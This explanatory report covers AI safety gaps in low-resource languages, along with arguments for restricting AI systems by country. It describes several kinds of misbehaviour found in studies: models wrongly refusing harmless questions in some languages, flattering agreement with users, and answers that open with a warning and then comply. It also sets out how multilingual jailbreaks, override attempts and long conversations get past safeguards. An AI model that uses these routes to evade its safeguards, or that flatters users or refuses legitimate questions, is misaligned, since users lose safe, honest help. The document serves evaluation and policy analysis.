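# Restricting AI systems in countries whose languages they handle less safely

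## What is a language-specific safety gap, and what could be restricted because of one?

A language-specific safety gap is a measured difference between how safely an AI system behaves in one language and in its best-tested language, usually English. The concern is greatest for low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few test sets, however many people speak them. Because of such a gap, a company or government might keep the system out of countries where people speak the weaker language, or offer only part of it there. A regional restriction is any rule or company decision that withholds, delays, limits or attaches conditions to a system in a given territory.

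In September 2026, the press reported a machine translation error involving Tigrinya, which about 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Intravenous antibiotics had become "intravenous insecticides", according to Rina Chandran's article in Rest of World, which is quoted in the blog post *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes*. The finding comes from an earlier study. *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025) tested Google Translate on English health sentences, translating 500 into Tigrinya and 500 into Amharic, Ethiopia's official language. Half came from World Health Organization documents and half from the discharge notes of a Boston hospital. Native speakers graded each translation for accuracy and clinical risk, and a physician who speaks both languages checked the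 grades.

According to one note to a patient, IV antibiotics had improved an infection and the hospital was sending the patient home with oral antibiotics. The Tigrinya translation replaced "antibiotics" with "insecticide", so the patient had received insecticide by IV and was to keep taking it by mouth. The team rated this error life-threatening. Google Translate consistently made the same substitution, and neither rewording the English nor translating through Arabic fixed it.

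The retelling leaves out that the sentence came from a Boston hospital's discharge note. Someone holding such a note is probably in Massachusetts, so keeping Google Translate out of Eritrea and Ethiopia would not have helped them. The sample also leaned towards hard sentences, since the researchers chose them partly for their medical vocabulary and for how much their meaning changed when translated and then translated back. They judged 46.6% of the discharge-note translations inadequate across the two languages, which is probably a higher rate than an ordinary user would see. In a smaller pilot with Arabic, the figure was 6%. The two samples are not strictly comparable, but "gap" refers to this kind of difference.

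Products have improved since then, but unevenly. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) evaluated five families of commercial systems on pandemic-related sentences. The small Claude and Gemini models it tested could translate Tigrinya into English but not English into Tigrinya, so a health worker relying on one could read a patient's message but not reply in Tigrinya.

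### Why safety work is concentrated in English

A language model learns a language from text, which it takes in as tokens (words or pieces of words). *AfriqueLLM* (2026) trained existing models further on African languages. Researchers gathered about 5.3 billion tokens of Afrikaans for the project, 989 million of Amharic and 142 million of Tigrinya. Amharic has several times as many speakers as Afrikaans but less than a fifth as much text in this dataset.

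Safety training comes on top of this. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they preferred, which takes many graded examples. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and found that researchers had designed most such methods for English and that most languages lack the datasets these methods need. A model can learn to refuse harmful requests in English but refuse them less consistently in other languages. The review attributes this to too little text in those languages in the original training data, too few graded examples from native speakers, and poor transfer of what the model has learned about safety. Cohere, an AI developer, adds in *translating safety* that much of this work targets types of harm common in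 Western datasets, so even a perfect translation of it would miss local ones.

Further training on a new language can weaken a model's existing safeguards. This happened in one experiment in Lemofouet and colleagues' review, even though the added text was harmless. A local team that improves a model's Tigrinya may therefore need to repeat the safety work afterwards, which is the part it is least likely to have the money for.

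Many products also run a guardrail model, a separate classifier that screens requests or answers for harmful content. It has the same weakness if its developer trained it mainly on English. According to *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026), teams in the Global South often take models "off the shelf", with filters designed in English and checked on well-resourced languages. Their users, however, write in low-resource languages or mix two languages in a sentence, such as Hindi and English. One workaround is to translate everything into English before classifying it. In one of the reviewed studies, this worked better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. But the filter then depends on the translation, which can go wrong, as in the insecticide case.

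The same shortage limits the testing that could expose these problems. Song, Cho and colleagues (2026), writing for the UN Development Programme and the Korea AI Safety Institute in *Building Safer AI for All Languages*, say that nobody can yet systematically test AI systems for safety in most low-resource languages. A safety test is of little use unless the model can recognise the script, understand the question and follow the instruction. Research on Tigrinya is limited. In *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya*, Gaim and Park (2025) surveyed a little over a decade of work on everything from speech recognition to translation and found about 50 studies. In most of the world's languages, AI systems are therefore normally under-tested, meaning that developers offer them in a language without adequate safety results for it.

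How well a language is served depends only loosely on how many people speak it. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the models for each language on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers accounted for about 30% of the variation in the number of models (R² = 0.304, both on a logarithmic scale). Nigerian Pidgin has around 85 million speakers and 10 models. Breton has about 200,000 speakers and as many models as Igbo, which has 31 million speakers.

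How well a language is served seems to depend on its institutional backing. The best-served languages are nearly all official languages of states or international bodies, with schools, publishers and administrations that produce text. The European Union also pays to preserve its minority languages. Developers' tastes play a part too. Microsoft released a translator for Klingon, an invented language, in May 2013, when Somali and Igbo had no machine translation. Counting models measures developers' effort, but not whether any of the models is good or safe. But safety work needs the same text and native speakers as building models does, so it is unlikely to be spread more evenly than the models are.

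Price probably reinforces the pattern. Song and colleagues estimate that using an AI system in some languages costs up to five times as much as in English, partly because models process unfamiliar scripts and word structures less efficiently. Speakers of those languages pay more for a worse product, which probably reduces demand.

### What the measurements count

Tests of refusal rest on two numbers. The harmful-response rate is the share of harmful test requests that a system answers instead of declining. Suppose a system answers 2 out of 100 such requests in English and 20 of the same 100 in Hausa: the gap is 18 percentage points. (These figures are invented, and real ones vary a good deal with the system and the test.)

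The false-refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the system wrongly declines. Bansal and colleagues encountered false refusals when OpenAI's content filters blocked some of their translations of public-health sentences. Anyone setting a rule needs both this rate and the harmful-response rate, because a system that declined every request would have a harmful-response rate of zero but be useless.

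A model can also have a low harmful-response rate in a language because it handles that language poorly. One study in Lemofouet and colleagues' review found that models follow instructions less reliably in languages with less text, and a model that cannot understand a dangerous request cannot help much with it. Its harmful-response rate may then rise as it gets better at the language.

Neither number would have revealed the insecticide error, because the system was right to answer the harmless request but answered it incorrectly. Catching such errors takes a separate test of accuracy, preferably one that grades mistakes by how much damage they could do, as Nigatu and colleagues did. A system can do well on refusals in a given language and badly on medical accuracy, or the reverse, so a single "safety score" for Tigrinya would hide the difference.

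### Two harms that the debate often merges

People who use an AI system in a language it handles less safely can be harmed even when they aren't trying to bypass its safeguards. They can get a wrong dosage, a mistranslated instruction, or advice that the same system would have withheld in English. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a case in Hausa in which an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run) recommended toxic local products as safe for people.

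People who mean harm can use the same weakness from anywhere. In a summary of early research on GPT-4, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute distinguished the nearly 1.2 billion speakers of low-resource languages, who get less protection, from ill-intentioned outsiders, who can exploit the gap without belonging to the language community. When the harm involves chemical, biological or cyber weapons, people in London are in as much danger as people in Asmara. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, warns in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that English-only tests may understate what a model can supply, since some of the relevant knowledge exists mainly in other languages.

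A regional restriction can help with only one of the two harms. Suppose a developer blocks its chatbot in Eritrea. Patients in Asmara can no longer act on its bad medical advice, though they may turn to a worse source or get no advice at all. But someone in another country can still misuse the model by writing to it in Tigrinya, because the block doesn't fix the model's weakness. Addressing that misuse requires improving the model or its guardrails, or tightening control over who can use it in any country.

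The effect of restricting a system by country is less clear when the misuse is local. Song and colleagues say that low-resource languages amplify the risks of AI-assisted scams, disinformation and gender-based violence. The victims of a scam in Tigrinya are mostly Tigrinya speakers, and some of the scammers may live among them. Blocking the system in the country would hinder those scammers but not the ones abroad.

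A territorial block also misses many of the people it is meant to protect. Song and colleagues note that refugees and migrants rely heavily on translation tools, often in countries where few officials speak their language. Respond Crisis Translation, an organisation that works with asylum seekers, reports in *Lost in AI mistranslation* that machine translation errors create "inconsistencies" in asylum applications, which authorities then often reject. Yet the block would shut out everyone in the host state (the country where people use the system) who works in English or another well-tested language.

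Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, separates model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which depend on where and how people use it. One of her examples of a deployment risk is a medical translation tool that fails in a language nobody tested. She argues that international safety work concentrates on model risks. If she is right, the deployment harms that a regional restriction could reduce get less attention. Misuse through a language the system handles less safely is a model risk, but tests written in other languages may miss it.

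### What could be restricted, and by whom

Restrictions run from shutting a system out to printing a notice on it.

| Restriction | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| Refusal of entry | Nobody in the country may use the system, in any language |
| Delay until tested | The system stays out until it reaches a set test result in the local language |
| Removal of functions | The system is available without certain uses, such as medical advice or translation into the weak language |
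| Conditional entry | The system is available if the developer accepts duties, such as reporting incidents or having a person check medical output |
| Warning label | The full system is available, with a notice that its safety in the language is poor or unknown |

If a language has no adequate test set, a delay has no end date and is effectively a refusal until someone pays for the tests. Removing a function is the most adaptable option, because a developer can apply it to a language instead of a country. If Google stopped offering medical translation into Tigrinya everywhere, the restriction would cover the Boston patient too. Providers of dedicated translation systems already publish lists of the languages they support. A general chatbot will usually attempt whatever language the user writes in, so its developer would have to build the limit in, and the limit would work only as well as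 the system recognises the language.

Three parties can impose any of these restrictions. The developer can act fastest because it holds whatever test results exist, controls the accounts, and needs no new law to hold a product back, though it loses sales by doing so. Once an open-weight model has been downloaded, the developer no longer controls that copy, and the other parties largely lose control of it too.

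The host state has legal authority over what companies offer on its territory, and India's government tried to use such authority over under-tested models in a 2024 advisory. But many host states would have to decide without being able to assess the models themselves. "Most states cannot assess a frontier model today," Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, told a UN meeting, as KT Press reported in *AI Governance Cannot Be Inclusive Without Countries That Do Not Build AI* (2026). He offered Rwanda's National AI Agency as a regional host for shared testing. Without shared testing or something similar, these states have to rely on the developer's own results or restrict models on suspicion.

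The exporting state, the country from which the company supplies the system, can require testing in a language before the company offers the product abroad. It has authority over the developer that most host states lack, and often more expertise. Misuse through a language the model handles poorly can harm the exporting state's own citizens, so it has a selfish reason to want the model fixed. It has less reason to act on a bad translation that hurts people in Eritrea, whose own government is the one least able to check the translation.

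## How large are the gaps, and how well can they be measured?

In late 2023, Yong and colleagues reported that GPT-4 answered harmful requests in low-resource languages 79% of the time. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern across several models in 2024. In a test by Deng and colleagues, GPT-3.5, an older model, gave harmful answers to about 83% of the Swahili prompts.

Companies have since closed most of that gap, at least for single questions. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, on 47 of Deng's prompts. They ran the prompts in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 had a harmful-response rate above 10%, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model did best in English, but the differences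 between languages were small enough that chance could explain them (p = 0.089).

Longer conversations gave a very different result. Marx and Dunaiski first ran 55 scripted conversations, machine-translated for the four African languages. They then asked native speakers to correct the opening prompt and continue the conversation themselves. The table shows the harmful-response rates.

| Language | Scripted conversations, seven models | Conversations run by people, three models |
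|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |

In the scripted conversations, English was the least safe of the five languages. The models gave more irrelevant or nonsensical answers in isiXhosa and isiZulu, so the lower rate in isiXhosa doesn't show that the safeguards work better there. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that poor translation held the rates down in those two languages. It probably did, but better translation can't explain the whole increase in the last column, because the English rate also rose by 15 points and English needed no translation. The people running the conversations could adapt to the model's replies, and they didn't test Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the lowest rates.

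For these models, then, the length of the conversation mattered much more than the language. Studies that change both at once are hard to interpret. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) cites a test that found up to 195% more safety failures in other languages than in English. But the test compared long conversations in those languages with single prompts in English, so some of the difference probably comes from length.

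### Ten languages tested by governments

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a joint exercise in which government institutes covered more languages and more kinds of harm. Singapore led the exercise, and Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. The institutes ran the tests in the period up to February 2025.

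The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B). The English set had about 700 prompts, some of them harmless, in five categories: privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime, and attempts to override the model's instructions. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts across the other nine languages, though some languages got only part of the set. A language model acting as an automated judge graded the answers. People then graded them too, and the human verdict counted wherever the two differed.

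The main measure was the acceptability rate, the share of answers that were both safe and relevant. It averaged 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other (the team did not say which model got which score). English generally scored highest, but every other language was within roughly 10–15% of it. Mandarin and Japanese lagged behind English, as Swahili did, so having plenty of text in a language does not guarantee equal safety.

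These averages combine categories with very different results. The models did best on intellectual property in most languages and worst on override attempts, especially outside English. On privacy, they did worse in English than in other languages, with an acceptability rate about 8 points below that of the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

| Language | Result compared with English |
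|---|---|
| French | About 1 point apart on average; 6–8 points better on private information, 8–10 points worse on override attempts |
| Japanese | Override attempts succeeded 63.7% of the time against 26.3% in English on one model, and 33% against 23% on the other |
| Korean | Of 127 override attempts with different outcomes, 98 succeeded only in Korean and 29 only in English |
| Mandarin | Lower acceptability on both models; 65% and 67% on override attempts |
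| Swahili | About 50% acceptable on override attempts for at least one model; up to 31 points between the two models in the same category |
| Malay | Weaker than English; the models sometimes refused or gave a warning, then complied anyway |
| Farsi | Of 496 answers, 21 were unacceptable although the English answer was acceptable |
| Cantonese | No clear difference, on privacy and intellectual property only |
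| Telugu | Inconsistent, with many answers unrelated to the prompt |

The results for the languages in this table are not directly comparable, because the Cantonese and Farsi testers left out override attempts, which produced the widest gaps elsewhere. That may be part of why the Cantonese and Farsi results look better than the Japanese or Korean ones. Even so, the largest difference in the table is in Japanese, which is not a low-resource language, so a government would not have predicted it by looking only at how much text each language has.

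Override attempts are also deliberate misuse, so the widest gaps in this exercise concern the harm that a regional restriction does least to prevent. But some of the Farsi failures would affect ordinary users. A model was asked how to deal with a neighbour who was making unlicensed firearms. In English it advised avoiding contact and reporting him to the authorities, but in Farsi it advised talking to him directly.

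### Small models

Independent researchers mostly test small open-weight models, because they can run them cheaply and examine their internals. These models are far less capable than the leading systems, but the results still matter because local developers often build on such models.

Gaikwad tested Llama-3.1-8B on a laptop in about two hours. He took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English test set, and machine-translated them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A small guardrail model then graded the answers. He dropped 25 requests for copyrighted text because the model could reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones, and that lack of fluency would have been wrongly counted as good behaviour.

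On the remaining 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe answers in English. In the other languages it gave 35 out of 375 (9.3%), with little variation between them:

| Language | Unsafe answers out of 75 |
|---|---|
| English | 0 |
| Tagalog | 5 |
| Hindi | 7 |
| Yoruba | 7 |
| Swahili | 8 |
| Bengali | 8 |

Most of the unsafe answers were to requests that included some background material. The model answered 24 of these 125 requests unsafely (19%), compared with 11 of 250 plain requests (4%).

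No native speaker checked any of the answers. Gaikwad calls his figures a lower bound, because guardrail models do worse when prompts reflect local usage. But the guardrail model he used could have flagged harmless answers in languages it handles poorly, which would inflate the figures. He compares his 9.3% with the 79% that Yong and colleagues measured on GPT-4 and suggests that safety training has improved since. That may be right, but the two tests used different models and methods. His result is good evidence that the model he tested has a gap, but not of the gap's size.

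Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked at what happens inside models of 7 to 8 billion parameters when they read harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Each layer of a model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers. The team averaged these lists for harmful English prompts, did the same for safe ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, *r*(English), is the direction in which the model's internal state shifts when an English request is harmful. Earlier research has linked this shift to refusing. They then calculated the same difference for each African language, *r*(language), and worked out how much of the English signal it contained:

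retained signal = [*r*(English) · *r*(language)] ÷ [*r*(English) · *r*(English)] × 100%

The dot stands for the dot product, which grows as two lists point more closely in the same direction. If a model's internal state shifted for harmful Hausa exactly as it does for harmful English, the score would be 100%. A score of zero means the English signal is absent, and a negative score means the shift goes the opposite way.

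For versions of Mistral, Llama and Qwen 2.5, nearly every score was below 10%. Hausa scored 1% on Qwen 2.5 and slightly below zero on the other two. The exception was Swahili on Llama, at about 27%, but Swahili scored −7% on Mistral. How well safety training carries over seems to depend on the combination of model and language, so a good result for one model in Swahili is weak evidence that another model will do well in it.

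A model can show a weak refusal signal without giving a harmful answer. If it cannot follow an Amharic request, it may show no sign of refusing and still produce nothing useful. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that the measurement is probably distorted because these models break Amharic into so many fragments. But poor comprehension does not explain at least one case, in which Mistral complied with a harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili.

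The team also estimated that the models had about a 1% chance, on average, of producing a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry" or the Swahili "Samahani". This figure can understate how often models refuse, because a model can decline in other words. In the joint exercise, the models often did so in Farsi by offering a lawful alternative without saying no.

### When a bad answer looks safe

Nonsensical answers are a problem in nearly all of these tests. The Telugu tester in the joint exercise marked many answers harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. In one case, a model answered a question about a person's parents with an invented biography of a film star. The tester thought the safest response to most Telugu prompts would have been to reply that the model didn't understand the language, but the models rarely gave that reply.

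Some answers came back in the wrong language. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts in English and most of the rest in Mandarin. Graders could still judge whether such answers were safe, but they were partly measuring how the model behaves in English. An English answer may also be useless to the person who asked.

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring fixed replies instead of having models write their own. It studies sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the facts. For each prompt, the researchers prepared one reply that endorsed the user's claim and one that disagreed or declined. They then calculated the average probability the model assigned to the words of each reply and recorded which reply had the higher average.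 The test covered six open-weight models of 7 to 24 billion parameters, 38 languages and 33 topics. Two bilingual volunteers per language checked the translations.

All six models agreed with users more often in languages that were rare or absent in their training data. In five languages that are almost absent, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, the agreement rate was higher than in the 19 best-resourced languages by 11 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 36 points for Sarvam-M. The gap varied little by topic. For Qwen 2.5, it was 18 points on neutral topics and 20 on dangerous ones such as illegal activities and drugs. Several models preferred the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in those five languages.

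Part of this may still be poor comprehension. A model that understood nothing would presumably choose roughly at random and agree about half the time, which would look like a rise if it rarely agreed in English. Rates above 70% are harder to explain that way. The gap can also disappear. In the same study, Gemma 3 12B and Sarvam-M did about as well in a middle group of 14 languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, as in the best-resourced ones. Shah and colleagues credit training aimed at the middle group.

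### How reliable are automated judges?

Grading thousands of answers by hand is expensive, particularly in languages where few people have the necessary training, so researchers often use an automated judge. Vij and colleagues compared one with human graders. Their labels differed 18.9% of the time in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English, the rate was 5% or less.

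These percentages overstate how well the judge performed. Since most answers are acceptable, a judge can agree with people nearly all the time and still miss half of the unacceptable ones. For one set of 400 Japanese prompts, human graders rejected 81 of the first model's answers, and the judge had passed 40 of those. They rejected 30 of the second model's answers, and the judge had passed 19. The judge never rejected an answer that the humans accepted. Using the judge alone would have put the first model's rate of unacceptable answers at 10% instead of 20%.

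The most common cause was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. The judge often treated the warning as sufficient. In Farsi, it recognised refusals only at the start of an answer, although Farsi refusals tend to begin with an explanation. It also gave different verdicts on English and Farsi versions of the same story about a man defending his town with illegal ammunition. The man was called "Caleb" in the English version and had an Afghan name in the Farsi one.

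Some of the automated judge's mistakes made the models look safer, but in Swahili the judge also rejected some answers that the human graders considered harmless. A fixed correction to automated scores therefore won't work, because the right correction depends on which way the judge errs in each language.

Human grading has its own weaknesses. The Japanese graders could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The four Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other, and sometimes one of them changed their mind on a second reading. Telugu and Farsi each had only one grader. In French, people and the judge agreed 97% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, but disagreed more often on whether it was a refusal. The overall disagreement figures may therefore combine disagreement about safety with disagreement about what counts as a refusal.

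The evidence for Hausa is worse. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) cites one test set on which an automated judge agreed with human graders only 69.4% of the time. A 10-point gap between Hausa and English would mean very little if that judge had done the grading.

Oppong and colleagues chose not to use automated judges for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili because they considered the judges too unreliable. This is partly why their study has no harmful-response rates, which are hardest to measure reliably in the languages where people most want them.

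### Translated and locally written tests

Most safety tests in other languages start from English prompts, and translation can change what a prompt asks. In the joint exercise, an English prompt asked a model to "forge" someone's handwriting. The Malay version used a word closer to "copy", which sounds innocent, so a more helpful answer in Malay would not have shown a weaker safeguard. The Telugu prompts taken from a Japanese dataset were translated into English first, so any mistake in the English carried over into the Telugu.

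Even careful projects produce test sets whose quality varies by language. Onuoha and colleagues describe a test set whose makers used the same English source material and translation step for Hausa and Swahili, and had one native speaker check 20 samples in each language. They set a minimum translation score of 70. The policy documents scored 93.3 in Swahili and 66.4 in Hausa, but the makers released the Hausa version anyway.

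Even perfectly translated prompts would test only for the harms that English speakers thought of. Laws also differ between countries. One prompt in the joint exercise was a request for the text of T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", meant as a test of copyright, but the Cantonese grader applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired. The Farsi tester pointed out that the prompts were in formal Farsi, while people may well write to a chatbot in informal Farsi, which is substantially different.

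Onuoha and colleagues examined 20 datasets used to train or test models for safety in Hausa, Swahili or French. For each of six kinds of harm, they checked whether the datasets had material written by native speakers or taken from real use of the language.

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted from English only | Native |
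| Extremism | None | Native, in part | Translated only |
| Sexual content | Translated only | Adapted from English only | Native |
| Misinformation | Translated or synthetic only | Native | Translated only |

The blank for self-harm in Hausa is the most worrying entry. People often talk about suicide indirectly, in idioms that vary by language, and none of these datasets would show whether a model recognises them in Hausa. Swahili has native material on misinformation and French has none, because researchers collected the Swahili material around a Kenyan election. Coverage therefore depends on local initiative as well as the amount of text available.

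The number of datasets can also overstate how well a language is covered. Four of the nine Swahili datasets draw on the same pool of tweets, with different labels. For one Hausa test set, the paper describes 986 prompts but the download contains 300. Every Hausa dataset uses the Latin alphabet, although some people write Hausa in Ajami, a script derived from Arabic.

One possible remedy is to have native speakers rewrite the prompts. Oppong and colleagues paired each literal translation with a version that expressed the same harmful request in local terms. The rewriting made little difference overall. The models' internal responses to the two versions were almost identical, and the chance of a stock refusal was about 1% for both. These small models had hardly any refusal signal for the rewriting to weaken, so locally written prompts may matter more once a model has working safeguards in a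 language.

### What developers test

According to the Frontier Model Forum, most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Public tests of whether AI systems help with advanced cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons are especially concentrated in English.

The text-and-image version of AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers English, French and Chinese, with Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese planned. No African language is on either list. PolyGuard, a collection of 1.9 million examples for training guardrail models, covers 17 languages but not Hausa or Swahili, according to Onuoha and colleagues.

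They also warn against relying too heavily on a developer's claim to have tested a model in a dozen languages. A dataset with 20,000 examples in 14 languages may contain only a few hundred machine-translated prompts in one of them, checked by a single person. The claim would be accurate but would provide almost no evidence of how safely the model handles that language.

The Frontier Model Forum's own advice is stricter than much of this practice. It recommends that developers validate automated judges separately for each language, involve native speakers who also know the technical subject, and publish results by language and type of harm instead of one overall score. Since nobody can test 7,000 languages in depth, it suggests full testing for some priority languages, basic testing for others, and a minimum standard for low-resource ones. It recommends covering more languages in tests of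 deliberate misuse, because an attacker can pick any language, including one that few people normally use with the product.

It also recommends that developers test the model and the finished product separately. When safety declines outside English, it is unclear whether the model, the filters around it, or both are failing. Testing only the bare model may overstate the risk to users of a chatbot with good filters. But a local company may build on the same model without those filters, and testing only the chatbot gives little information about how safe the result will be.

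### Which gaps are established for current models

The evidence for recent models is strongest on language quality. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) covers newer systems than any of the refusal studies. It scores how well a text is preserved when translated through a series of languages and back. Gemini-3-Flash scored 91.0 on well-resourced languages and 75.4 on African and South American ones, where the next-best model, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 43.7. These scores don't measure safety directly, but a model that garbles a text in translation is a poor source of medical instructions. Together with the failures in Tigrinya that Bansal and colleagues found, the scores are good evidence that current models are still much less accurate in some languages.

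The case is weaker for refusals. Onuoha and colleagues describe the models in Marx and Dunaiski's test as models of 2026, but they came out in 2024 and early 2025. Those models showed no statistically clear gap on single harmful questions, and in long conversations they failed often in every language, including English. For small and mid-sized open-weight models, several independent tests found that safeguards weaken outside English, though the size of the gap varies with the model, the language and the grader. None of these studies measured harmful-response rates for the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered in autumn 2026. The gap may or may not persist in those models, and a government that wanted to restrict one of them over its refusals in Hausa or Amharic would first have to commission a test.

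## What are the arguments for holding a system back?

The arguments for holding AI systems back are easiest to follow from an earlier case, Facebook in Myanmar. By the mid-2010s Facebook was the main way people there used the internet, but the company had very few reviewers who could read Burmese. Posts calling for violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, often stayed up. In 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. The next year, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred and had responded too slowly. In November 2018 the company admitted that it hadn't done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence.

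War broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020. The next year Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal documents showing that the company lacked classifiers to find harmful posts in some of Ethiopia's main languages. The son of a murdered Ethiopian professor has since sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, in Kenya.

In both countries a company offered its product before it could properly read what people wrote there, and local people suffered as a result. The comparison with AI systems is limited, because a chatbot answers one person at a time and its mistakes spread only if someone passes them on, while a social network carries one person's post to thousands of others. A government restriction would also probably not have protected the Rohingya, since Myanmar's army was itself spreading propaganda against them. The army did block Facebook in February 2021,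 days after seizing power, when its opponents were using the site to organise.

People who want AI companies to do better in countries whose languages their systems handle less safely rely on four main arguments. The table shows the strong form of each, which concludes that a system should be restricted.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Equal protection | A company sells one product to everyone. Some users run a higher risk only because of their language. | The company should hold the product back from those users until the risks are about equal. |
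| Informed consent | People can accept a risk if they know roughly how large it is. Nobody has measured the risk in their language. | The company should hold the product back until someone has measured it. |
| Incentives | Companies fix the faults that cost them sales. Poor safety in a low-resource language costs them almost nothing. | Access to the market should depend on test results. |
| Weak remedies | An error does more harm where courts and regulators can't correct it. Many under-tested languages are spoken in such countries. | A system should pass a stricter check before it enters those countries. |

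### Equal protection

People who use a chatbot in Hausa see the same brand and the same promises as people who use it in English, so a difference in risk needs some justification. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* describes safety across languages as a matter of "fairness and participation", because the harms fall mostly on communities that are already marginalised. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company that markets a system as multilingual has made a promise about how evenly its safety extends across languages.

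Some of the evidence Lucas and colleagues cite shows that the inequality comes largely from safety training. Before its safety training, Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, gave harmful answers at nearly the same rate in well-resourced languages (77.4%) and low-resource ones (80.4%). Afterwards, the rates were 35.6% and 57.0%, drops of about 42 and 23 points. Lucas and colleagues took these figures from a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues, and say that others need to replicate its main results.

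If the figures are right, the developer created the gap without making anyone less safe. Speakers of low-resource languages also gained protection, but less than English speakers did. Withholding the model from them wouldn't make the two groups equal, because they would go from a worse product to none while English speakers kept theirs. Withdrawing it from English speakers as well would restore equality, but it would leave them worse off without helping anyone else. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection.

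The argument therefore also needs the premise that the product does more harm than good to people who use it in the weaker language. A safety gap between languages can't establish this, however large it is. A system can be twice as risky in Hausa as in English and still be worth having in Hausa, while a system that is equally risky in both languages can do more harm than good in each.

Not every model is less safe in some languages than in others. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) tested five leading models of the time on 100 harmful requests in each of the European Union's 24 official languages. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 answered more of them in languages with less text online, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B showed no clear trend. The study used machine translation and an automated judge, so small differences mean little.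 Of 19 harmful requests that at least one model had answered in Latvian, two had become harmless in translation. Even so, an equal-protection case has to be made separately for each model. It would also sometimes apply to English speakers. In the joint government exercise, models did worse on privacy in English than in other languages, which by the same reasoning would favor withholding them from English speakers, though nobody suggested this.

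Equal treatment also applies to refusals. Lucas and colleagues describe a test by Shen and colleagues in which GPT-4 declined to answer a question in Javanese about the mass killings in Indonesia in 1965–66 but gave a substantive answer in English. Lucas and colleagues consider such refusals a second harm to the same people, and want developers to report them alongside harmful answers. Kanepajs and colleagues found no evidence that models refused harmless requests more often in European languages with less text. But anyone who regards a wrongful refusal as unequal treatment has a reason to be wary of excluding a country, because that means refusing every request from it.

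Kanepajs and colleagues point out that Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on language, and suggest that failing to meet basic safety standards in every language could violate it. But someone who lost access to a product because of their language could cite the same article.

### Informed consent

Most people think adults are entitled to take risks if they know what they are accepting. But nobody, including the company, knows what risks an under-tested system poses, so users can't knowingly accept them.

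The users can't easily find out for themselves either. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that producing fluent text is easier than producing factual text, and that people often take a confident tone as a sign of reliability. A Tigrinya speaker who reads that she has received "intravenous insecticides" may suspect a mistake. But the report also lists translations into Tigrinya that turned smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes. Those are plausible diagnoses, so a patient would have little reason to question them.

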